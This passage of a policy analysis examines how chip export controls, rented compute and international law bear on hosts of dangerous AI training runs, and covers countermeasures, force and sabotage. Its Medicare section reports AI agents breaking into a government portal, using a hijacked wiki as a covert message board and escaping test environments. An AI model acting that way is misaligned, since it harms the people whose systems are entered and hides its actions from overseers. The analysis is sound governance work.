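The closest any government has come to exchanging chips for good conduct was a rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule was meant to give countries and companies access to the best American chips and models if they accepted certain safety and security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, so nobody knows how many governments would have changed their laws to get the chips.

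The controls on China show how a supplier uses its leverage. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In late 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, a powerful chip but not its best. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, replaced a presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* reports that the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. If all of them arrived and each matched an H100, they would fill about 90 clusters of 10,000 chips.

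According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the main conditions for these licenses are that American buyers must have enough chips, a third party in the United States must test the product, and exporters must guard against misuse by customers and remote users. None requires China to regulate training. Belfield had expected the export controls to last because both American parties supported them, and had presented his agreement as a way for China to gain some relief from the controls by accepting safeguards. The United States has since given China considerable relief without asking for those safeguards.

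Smuggling also weakens the controls. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. MIRI's figure for a 16-chip cluster implies a price of about $31,000 per H100. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, or fewer after including the cost of the rest of each server. That is less than a tenth of the number approved for legal sale in six months, but it is only one case. In 2024 Belfield described smuggling as relatively small, a description that is harder to defend after a prosecution of this size.

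The controls did have some effect, since Chinese companies would hardly have gone to such trouble if they could have bought all the chips they wanted. But the controls provide much more evidence about whether a supplier can make chips scarce than about whether scarcity makes a government regulate AI, because Washington barely tried to use them to bring about regulation.

### Who answers for rented chips?

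Chinese companies could also rent chips outside China, mostly in Southeast Asia and especially Malaysia. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October that this remote access supplied 24 percent of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

The Commerce Department restricted this practice in the same November rule that imposed new licenses on five countries' chip imports. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". For an H100, this measure is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the 16 bits in each number:

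990 × 16 = 15,840,

so the threshold is about 760 chips. A data center anywhere in the world needs an American license to receive covered chips if it will rent more than that to companies based in China or about 20 other countries. Those already renting to such companies have 90 days to get a license or drop the customers. The rule would do little to enforce a ceiling on training. At half their top speed, 760 H100s reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month.

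The rule puts most of the burden on companies, because data centers and chip exporters must find out who owns their customers. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that American controls already require a license for a company whose ultimate parent is in China, even if it receives the chips in another country.

The Commerce Department also warned host states that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or by adding names to its trade blacklist. This is probably the closest existing equivalent to a penalty for lax supervision, although the offense is helping China obtain computing power, regardless of how safely the customer trains its models. At about the same time, Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. This may have been a response to American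 pressure, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

Suppose a Chinese developer trains a dangerous model in Malaysia on chips owned by a Singaporean cloud company. Malaysia should have the first duty to stop the run, because only its officials can enter the building or cut the power. They can also learn how many chips are there, but they may not know what a customer is computing. Singapore can find that out more easily, because it can make the cloud company identify its customers and keep records. China has authority over the developer and can punish its executives even though the chips are abroad.

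Holding only Malaysia responsible would be unfair if the other two governments knew more, and it would let China move its riskiest projects abroad without penalty. But if only China were responsible, the government best able to stop the run would have no duty to do so. It makes more sense to give each government a duty over the part it controls, as MIRI's drafts do, and to base the penalty on what it knew or could reasonably have discovered.

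Some of the trade proposals would work better than others in this case. The IAIO's import ban would depend on where a model was trained, so the developer would need Malaysia to be certified. Once certified, Malaysia would have to keep unlicensed developers out of its data centers. The Secure Chips Agreement is easier to evade, because a country that had lost access to chips could rent them from one that complied. Belfield proposes that cloud companies report large foreign computing jobs to the government, which would help only if the government then refused the dangerous ones.

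### Can anyone discipline the suppliers?

Chip controls give other countries almost no power over the United States, which is home to most of the leading AI companies. American companies depend on Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories, so in theory those suppliers could cut them off. But Belfield says the other suppliers take part in the current controls partly because of their alliances with the United States, so they are very unlikely to turn the same controls against it. He relies instead on the suppliers' own fear of dangerous AI. The IAIO's import ban is a better answer, because a large market such as the European Union could use it against the United States. But doing so would badly hurt the EU too, since its own businesses use American AI.

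Countries without advanced chips may see these schemes as a cartel. Belfield acknowledges that his agreement, like the NPT, would draw complaints that it unfairly divides countries into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not. He expects resentment from large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. His main reply is that critics must take into account the export controls that already affect the whole world. This is a reason to prefer his agreement to the controls, but it does not make the agreement fair.

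Events in 2026 strengthened the complaint, especially the November rule, which exempts American companies. Mint observes that American companies could get the chips that the Chinese customers lose, and calls the rule a victory in the race with China. A Malaysian minister could reasonably doubt that the next American restriction was about safety.

A published standard that any country can meet would be fairer. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could start the scheme and draw others in through trade. The full report would give countries without frontier AI seats on the IAIO's board and a share in the technology's benefits. It concedes, however, that a club of aligned countries setting its own rules would have less legitimacy with countries outside it. To be credible, the IAIO would probably have to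 show that it could deny a founder a certificate.

Restrictions also encourage other countries to make their own chips. China's Huawei already sells AI chips, though the United States warned in May 2025 that using some of them could lead to fines or prison, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Belfield answers that existing export controls already create this incentive, and that in 2024 Chinese self-sufficiency was still years if not decades away. A promise to restore supplies to countries that comply should weaken the incentive. But the United States has changed its policy so often since 2022 that even a government that intends to comply might want its own supplier.

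The leverage may also fade as the technology improves. In his essay for Persuasion, Miotti warns that within a few years, better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make it possible to build superintelligence with so few resources that the work could not be monitored. A country might then be dangerous without a large supply of imported chips.

Trade restrictions act too slowly to stop a training run on chips the host already has. The 53-day run described in the first section could begin and end within the 90 days that the November rule gives data centers to get a license. A supplier can more easily withdraw a finished model that it still runs on its own computers. Persuasion reports that the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, which led the company to disable both. A supplier can't do the same with chips that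 keep working without its permission. Export controls can therefore achieve the most before a large cluster is built, when the host still needs the chips and other governments still have time to negotiate.

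## What does international law say about the host state and about attacking it?

A host that already owns enough chips can finish a training run before trade restrictions hurt it. Other governments might then accuse it of breaking international law, or attack the data center. No treaty limits training, so both responses fall under general rules that courts and governments developed for other dangers, such as sea mines, factory smoke and cross-border raids. These rules probably require a host to supervise dangerous projects to some extent, but a state trying to enforce that duty will rarely find a court with jurisdiction. The rules on force are much firmer, and most of the proposed attacks would break them.

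### When a company's act counts as the state's

A state is not normally responsible for what private companies do. In 2001 the International Law Commission (ILC), a UN body of legal experts, set out exceptions that most governments and courts now accept. A company's act counts as the state's if the company was exercising governmental powers given to it by law, if it acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopted the act as its own.

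Courts require a high degree of control before they treat a private group's conduct as an act of the state. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. But it did not treat the rebels' crimes as American acts, because nobody had shown that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they committed them. By that standard, a military contract, building permit or subsidy would not make an AI company's training run an act of the state. An order from the defense ministry to carry out the run probably would.

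A state can also break a duty of its own. In 2007 the ICJ decided that the genocide at Srebrenica was not attributable to Serbia, because Serbia had not directed the Bosnian Serb forces who carried it out. But the court also found that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent genocide, because it had influence over those forces and did nothing to restrain them. The first section's example, in which ministers tolerate a firm's dangerous run for the sake of tax revenue, resembles the second finding. A neighboring country could hardly prove that the ministers controlled the run, but it might prove that they knew about it and let it continue. It would then have to identify the duty that the host state had broken.

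### Mines in a channel and smoke from a smelter

One possible legal basis for holding a host state responsible comes from the ICJ's first case. In 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The court never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania watched the channel so closely that it must have known about them and had warned nobody. The court said every state has an obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

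The judgment also bears on how to prove what a government knew. Control of a territory does not by itself prove that the government knew what was happening there, but the court allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Britain could not investigate inside Albania. A government accusing an AI host would be in the same position. It could ask the court to infer that ministers knew from customs records, the size of the power connection and visits by officials.

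The no-harm principle goes back to a dispute over a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farmland across the border in the United States. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible and imposed limits on the smelter's emissions, even though smelting was legal. The principle that later developed from the case requires states to take reasonable measures to prevent significant harm to other countries, even from lawful activities.

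Both rules have gaps when applied to AI. Training a model does not violate any other country's rights, so the Corfu Channel rule would usually apply only once someone used the model to violate them, or the model did so on its own. The no-harm principle applies earlier, but most of its history concerns pollution. The ILC's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm cover only activities that may cause harm "through their physical consequences". An explosion at a data center would clearly qualify, but a model that empties bank accounts abroad probably would not. It is unclear whether a model that disables a hospital's computers would.

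Governments also disagree about how far these duties extend to computer networks. In *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, Coco and de Souza Dias find that a patchwork of protective obligations applies. They criticize the "all-or-nothing" debate, in which states have either agreed to a special rule for cyberspace or have no obligation to be diligent there. Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland and France are among the states that consider due diligence in cyberspace legally binding. In 2021 a UN group of government experts said it expected states to take reasonable steps to end harmful activity on their territory, but called this a voluntary norm. The United States said the same year that it had not found enough state practice to establish a general obligation. Its position is important here because it hosts most of the leading AI companies.

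### The standard of care in the climate opinion

In July 2025, the ICJ gave its most detailed account of what due diligence requires, in an advisory opinion on climate change. Columbia Law School's *Doing the utmost* (2025) explains that the court treats due diligence as the standard for judging whether a state has met some other obligation, not as a duty in its own right. That obligation could be a treaty promise or the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. A state has to use its best efforts and all the means at its disposal, but it need not achieve a particular result.

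A state also cannot decide for itself how careful to be. The court expects it to have legislation, administrative procedures and a way of enforcing them, and to monitor both public and private operators. How much care is enough depends on the state's capabilities, the risk and urgency of the harm, the available science and the relevant international standards. The state must seek out scientific information, and the standard can become stricter as knowledge improves.

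The opinion also makes attribution unnecessary in many cases. A government that fails to regulate companies' emissions is responsible for its own failure, so nobody has to show that the companies acted on its behalf. Columbia Law School likewise describes the issue as the state's own regulatory performance.

If a court applied the same standard to AI, a rich host that had never asked what a 100-megawatt data center was computing would struggle to argue that it had done its utmost. A host that licensed developers, inspected the site and was deceived anyway would have a good defense. But a court would first need an obligation to which it could apply the standard, and the climate opinion provides one only for the environment. Judges assessing climate policy can also rely on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line, while no report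 on the danger of superintelligence has comparable authority.

### Do states already have to guard against extinction?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the missing obligation already exists. They start with the precautionary principle, under which governments should not postpone preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty when delay could have irreversible consequences. They consider this a general principle of international law and combine it with the right to life in human rights treaties, which requires governments to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. They conclude that because AI might cause human extinction, which is irreversible, states must act now to reduce the risk.

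Druzin and colleagues accept that scientists disagree about whether the threat exists, and that most experts who warn of it do not call it highly probable. That is why they need the precautionary principle. They also acknowledge that existing rules do not deal with the problem. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, does not specifically address extinction.

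The weakest part of the case is the legal status of the precautionary principle. The principle appears in many environmental treaties, but governments disagree about what it requires, and the United States has long preferred the term precautionary "approach", which it uses to mean something that creates no general duty. It would be easier to defend the argument that a court could use uncertainty about AI to make an existing duty stricter, without deriving a new one from precaution alone, because the ICJ's climate opinion lists precaution among the factors that determine how diligent a state must be.

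Critics cited in the article object that the precautionary principle can forbid everything, since regulation and inaction both carry risks. A government might argue that delaying AI endangers lives by delaying medicines. Druzin and colleagues could answer that a later medicine is better than extinction, and that the irreversible risk should count for more. That seems right if the chance of extinction is appreciable. But if any conceivable chance were enough, the principle would have no limit. A one-in-100,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, and someone can imagine such a chance for almost any new technology. A workable rule would require some credible evidence that the danger is real.

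Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes only a duty to regulate, not a specific ceiling on computation. A host government could reasonably choose licensing, safety tests or liability over MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but having no policy at all would be much harder to defend.

### Is a risk enough without any harm?

A state's duty to prevent harm begins before the harm happens, but others cannot always hold it responsible before then. In the Srebrenica case, the ICJ said the duty to prevent genocide begins when a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk, but a court can find a violation only if genocide then takes place. If judges applied the same rule to extinction by AI, they could never find a violation in time to prevent it.

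A state can breach other duties even if no significant harm is proved. In 2015 the ICJ found that Costa Rica had broken international law by failing to assess the environmental effects of a road beside a river it shares with Nicaragua, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused it significant harm. Nicaragua's only remedy was the court's declaration of the breach. A host state that approved an enormous training run without any safety assessment might be in breach on the same reasoning, with an equally mild consequence.

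The ILC's articles on prevention support this view because they define risk to include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". The drafters had in mind accidents such as reactor meltdowns, which everyone agrees can happen. Many researchers dispute that AI could cause human extinction, so the definition helps only once a court accepts that the disaster is possible.

Human rights law gives Druzin and colleagues the most support. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said in 2018 that a state can violate the right to life by failing to deal with a reasonably foreseeable threat, even if nobody dies. But an individual who complains must still show that the threat affects them personally. In 1996 the committee rejected a complaint by two residents of French Polynesia about French nuclear tests nearby, because they had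 not shown a real threat to their lives. Someone complaining about a data center on another continent would probably find it even harder to show such a threat.

### Who could sue?

The ICJ can hear a case between states only if both have consented. Some states have accepted its jurisdiction in advance for most disputes, but the United States announced in 1985 that it was withdrawing its acceptance, and China's present government has never accepted it in this way. Another state could take either country to the court over a training run only if that country agreed or a treaty binding it gave the court jurisdiction. Individuals cannot complain to the Human Rights Committee about either country, because China has signed but not ratified the treaty on civil and political rights, and the United States has not accepted the complaints procedure.

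In 2014 the Marshall Islands tried to sue nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament, but only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction. The court dismissed those three cases in 2016, finding that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. A small state could expect no better result against an AI host, since the Marshall Islands failed even though it had suffered from American nuclear tests and could cite a treaty about disarmament.

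An advisory opinion is more realistic. The UN General Assembly can request one without the consent of the states concerned, as it did on climate change after a campaign led by Vanuatu. An opinion on AI would not be binding, so the United States and China could ignore it. But the many smaller host states could still learn from it what courts would expect of them, and it might settle whether the duty to prevent harm applies to harm caused by software.

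Several lawyers want states to make new rules. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that company leaders' warnings call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. They add in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain development and deployment in ways outsiders can verify and audit.

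If that is correct, an agreement would give a host state much clearer duties than a court could derive from cases about cross-border pollution from smelters. But a state is not legally obliged to do something just because it would be rational, and the sections on sabotage and verification gave reasons to doubt both claims.

### The Medicare break-in

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that OpenAI has admitted that its agents broke into the portal and hijacked a German wiki to use as a covert message board. These admissions do not establish whether Australia sought redress from OpenAI or the United States. Australia has a much stronger legal case against OpenAI than against the United States.

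Unauthorized access to restricted data is a crime in Australia, and companies have no state immunity. Prosecutors would still have to prove intent or some other fault by OpenAI, which is harder if nobody told the agent to do what it did. A regulator or a civil court could instead ask whether the company had taken reasonable care to contain its agents, which is an easier question.

A claim against the United States would face several obstacles. OpenAI is a private company, and nothing suggests that American officials ordered or controlled the intrusion, so the intrusion is not attributable to the US government. Even if it were, the United States might not have broken any rule. International law has no general ban on spying, and states disagree about whether merely entering a foreign government's computer violates its sovereignty. Reading some files would also probably not count as significant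 harm.

That leaves the Corfu Channel duty, which depends on what American officials knew. They could hardly have prevented an intrusion they had no warning of. Australia has said that a state should take reasonable steps to stop a wrongful cyber operation from its territory if it knows about the operation and is able to stop it. The United States could comply by making sure the agent had been shut down and helping Australian investigators.

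Australia would have a stronger claim after a second break-in. By late summer the American government knew that agents from several companies had escaped their test environments, so it could no longer claim to be surprised. If another agent altered patients' records and several Australians died as a result, Australia could point to serious harm, a known danger and a government with ample means to act. The September accord at the White House would be poor evidence of best efforts, since it is voluntary and sets no penalties. Australia would still need American consent to take the case to the ICJ.

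### What a wronged state may do

A state can usually put pressure on a host by ending chip sales, cancelling a summit or refusing visas without needing a legal justification, because it never promised to do otherwise. If it did promise, for instance in a trade or aviation treaty, it may be able to suspend the promise as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that responds to an earlier wrong by the other state.

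Countermeasures must aim to make the host comply, not to punish it. They must be proportionate and as reversible as possible, and they must end when the host complies. The injured state must normally offer to negotiate and ask the host to stop before taking countermeasures, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights without waiting for talks. A government that misjudges the facts and takes countermeasures against a host that broke no rule is itself violating international law.

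Under this last condition, other states cannot take countermeasures against a host that made reasonable checks but was deceived by a firm, even though the dangerous run took place. They could still refuse to sell it chips. A rival's lead in AI does not justify countermeasures either. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* concludes that Chinese AI research is not, in most cases, an unlawful intervention in American affairs that would permit countermeasures.

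The law is also unclear on who may respond to a danger that threatens everyone. The International Law Commission (ILC) left open whether states that have suffered no particular injury can take countermeasures on behalf of all. The sanctions that many countries imposed on Russia after 2022 suggest growing support for such measures, but governments have not agreed on a rule. Countermeasures may not involve the use of force, whoever takes them.

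### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another. The Lieber Institute lists three exceptions: the consent of the state concerned, authorization by the UN Security Council, and self-defense against an actual or imminent armed attack.

The host state's consent would be the easiest legal basis for destroying a data center. A weak government that had lost control of a site to an armed group could invite foreign forces to close it. The Security Council could authorize an attack without the host's consent, but any of its five permanent members can veto the decision. The United States and China could therefore each block a strike on its own territory or on a friendly state.

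The ban on threats complicates deterrence by sabotage. The ICJ said in 1996 that threatening to use force is illegal if using that force would be. A public warning that missiles will destroy any data center that crosses a red line is therefore lawful only if the strike would be. The same applies to the ultimatum that diplomats deliver to North Korea in Yudkowsky's scenario. Clear warnings may prevent wars, as he argues, but they do not make the threatened attack legal. Governments with nuclear weapons routinely issue conditional threats, and usually describe them as promises of self-defense.

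### How imminent is a training run?

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read this literally and would not allow a state to use force until it is attacked. Many governments also accept self-defense against an attack that is about to happen. The classic test for this comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamboat that carried supplies from New York State to rebels in Canada. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and burned it. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later demanded that Britain show a need for self-defense that was instant and overwhelming and left no choice of means and no time for deliberation.

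The *Caroline* case is unusually relevant because the danger came from a private group on the territory of a state that was not at war with Britain. But the rebels had already taken up arms, while a training run is several steps further from violence. Someone would still have to finish the model, the model would have to be dangerous, and a government would have to use it for an attack.

The United States and some other governments have favored a looser test, under which the timing of an attack matters less than whether the victim is about to lose its last chance to prevent it. The best legal argument for strikes on AI projects is that nobody will be able to stop ASI once it exists, so the last chance comes during training. That argument still assumes that the developer intends to attack, and most foreign AI companies are trying to sell a product. The Lieber Institute considers it extremely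 unlikely that China's development of AI would count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. A training run that China's leaders had privately described as a weapon for disarming their rivals would be a much harder case.

Loss of control fits self-defense even less well, because a model that escapes against its developers' wishes is an accident. Governments may sometimes plead necessity when an accident threatens an essential interest. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker that had run aground off Cornwall, to burn the oil before it reached the coast, and no government protested. But the wreck lay in international waters, and the ILC's rules do not let a state plead necessity to excuse breaking the most basic prohibitions, which most lawyers take to include aggression against another country.

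A state could therefore lawfully shoot at a few soldiers crossing its border but would have no clear right to bomb a laboratory that was about to kill everyone by mistake. Defenders of preventive strikes can reasonably call that absurd. But the attacker would be relying on its own forecast, and the ban on force exists partly because governments have so often started wars based on mistaken or dishonest forecasts.

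### What the Security Council said about Osirak

Israel relied on such a forecast in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor in Iraq. It argued that the reactor would soon help Iraq build a nuclear bomb to use against Israel. It also argued that it had to attack before the reactor began operating, because a later strike would have spread radioactive material. An AI power might similarly argue that it had to destroy a data center before the model was finished.

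Twelve days after the raid, the Security Council unanimously condemned it in Resolution 487 as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The resolution also declared Iraq entitled to redress and recognized all states' right to develop technology for peaceful purposes. A country whose data center had been bombed would quote that last passage. The Council imposed no sanctions on Israel, so the condemnation did it fairly little harm.

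The American vote is the most informative, because the United States was Israel's closest ally. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, explained the vote by saying that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means of settling the dispute. Her explanation leaves open whether Washington would have accepted a strike after diplomacy failed. Most other members rejected Israel's claim of self-defense more broadly.

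Later practice is less consistent. The Security Council did not condemn Israel's 2007 strike in Syria, and even most Arab governments said little about it. Nor did the Council condemn the 2025 attacks on Iran, though the United States could have vetoed any resolution. Some lawyers see a growing tolerance for attacks on nuclear programs, but silence is weak evidence of this because a government may keep quiet to avoid a quarrel. Attacks on nuclear sites are also easier to justify than attacks on AI data centers, because the harm a nuclear bomb can do is well known.

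### Hosts that are unwilling or unable

The United States and several allies also claim a right to use force against an armed group in another country if that country is unwilling or unable to stop it. The United States used this argument to justify attacking the Islamic State in Syria in 2014, as did Australia in 2015. The claimed right overlaps with the harboring doctrine but goes further, since a government can be unable to act without having sheltered anyone. Mexico, Brazil and other states have objected to it, and the ICJ has never endorsed it.

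The test does not remove the need for an armed attack, even though it seems at first to fit AI companies in badly governed countries. Islamic State fighters had been killing people in Iraq, whose government asked for help. A company training a model has not attacked anyone, and the host state's failure to regulate it cannot turn the training into an attack.

Even a government that accepts the "unwilling or unable" test would normally have to ask the host to act first, unless asking would be futile or would ruin the operation. In the earlier example of a 56-hour run, the ministers were neither unwilling nor unable, since they could have cut off the power once someone told them. An attacker that sent bombers without first asking them to act would fail the test.

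### Can a treaty permit an attack?

MIRI's draft treaty justifies its Protective Actions by claiming that self-defense may require states to act before anyone has built ASI. That could be true in an extreme case, with strong evidence that a hostile government was about to finish such a system and use it. But the claim does not justify the draft's actual trigger, which is an unauthorized training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Exceeding that limit is very poor evidence of an imminent armed attack, since DeepSeek-V3 exceeded it and no attack followed. The treaty's members can agree among themselves to presume that such a run is an attempt to build ASI, but a court applying the UN Charter would not have to accept that presumption.

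By joining the treaty, a state might also be consenting in advance to other members using force against it. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets it intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Under a 1960 treaty, Greece, Turkey and Britain guaranteed the constitution of Cyprus and reserved a right to take action to restore it. Turkey cited that right when it invaded the island in 1974, and Turkish troops are still there. Lawyers disagree about whether any such clause can authorize force if the government objects at the time. The UN Charter prevails over other treaties, so a member under attack could argue that its earlier signature had no legal effect.

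A treaty creates no obligations for a state without that state's consent, so the ceiling on training would not bind countries that never joined. Exceeding it would not be a wrong against the members, so they could not take countermeasures on that ground, let alone use force. The members' promise not to retaliate against a lawful Protective Action would not bind non-members either. A former member would regain the same protection when its withdrawal took effect.

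Pressure to join has legal limits too. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state's consent was obtained by an unlawful threat of force. If the coalition threatened a country's data centers with missile strikes unless it signed, the signature might not be binding. Governments negotiating the convention in 1969 refused to extend this rule to economic pressure, so refusing to sell chips to a country until it joined would not void its consent.

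The coalition can lawfully bind outsiders only through the Security Council. In 2004 the Council's Resolution 1540 required every country to prevent private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It applied even to India, Pakistan and Israel, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar resolution could oblige every host to stop training runs above a limit, and a later one could authorize force against a host that refused. Each would need at least nine votes from the Council's fifteen members. The United States and China would have to agree, as they would under MIRI's November agreement, and so would Russia, Britain and France. A coalition that could not win this approval would have a weak claim to be acting for humanity.

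### Sabotage short of force

Most covert operations against an AI project would not count as force, so the question of self-defense would not arise. Governments that have published their views usually decide whether a cyber operation counts as force by comparing its scale and effects with those of a physical attack. The table applies that approach to five ways of interfering with a training run. Its answers are only probable, because no court has ruled on any of the five.

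| Operation | Is it force? | Other rules it might break |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the model | No | Possibly sovereignty |
| Corrupting the training data | Probably not | Sovereignty; the ban on intervention if the aim is coercion |
| Erasing the saved checkpoints | Probably not | As above |
| Disabling the cooling until thousands of chips burn out | Probably | Sovereignty and the ban on intervention |
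| Blacking out the region, including its hospitals | Yes, if people die or the damage is severe | Sovereignty and the ban on intervention |

The Lieber Institute examines cyber sabotage, using the example of American hackers who secretly corrupt the data on which Chinese models train. It finds no rule that makes such sabotage unlawful in itself, and concludes that carefully designed operations could legally slow China's progress. It notes that many people regard Stuxnet as a use of force, although no state has officially said so.

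The main constraint is the ban on intervention, which forbids one state to coerce another in matters that each may decide for itself. According to the Lieber Institute, whether sabotage breaks this ban depends on the result the saboteur intends. Corrupting data may be lawful if the aim is to gain time, but may be unlawful if the aim is to dictate China's policy. This view is fairly permissive, since France and several other countries hold that an operation with harmful effects on their territory can violate their sovereignty even without coercion. Britain denies that any such separate rule exists.

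Because the law on coercion focuses on intention, a secret operation that only delays a rival is easier to defend than an announced one that comes with a demand to stop. But deterrence under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on announcing the threat and its conditions, so the version of MAIM most likely to restrain a host is also the most likely to be unlawful coercion.

If the host has already broken a binding duty, sabotage could be a lawful countermeasure, provided that the other state had asked the host to stop and the damage was proportionate and largely reversible. Pausing a run, or encrypting a checkpoint and handing over the key when the host complies, would fit these conditions much better than erasing the model. A treaty that obliged hosts to prevent large training runs would therefore make more forms of pressure lawful against members that breached it, even if it contained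 no clause on force.
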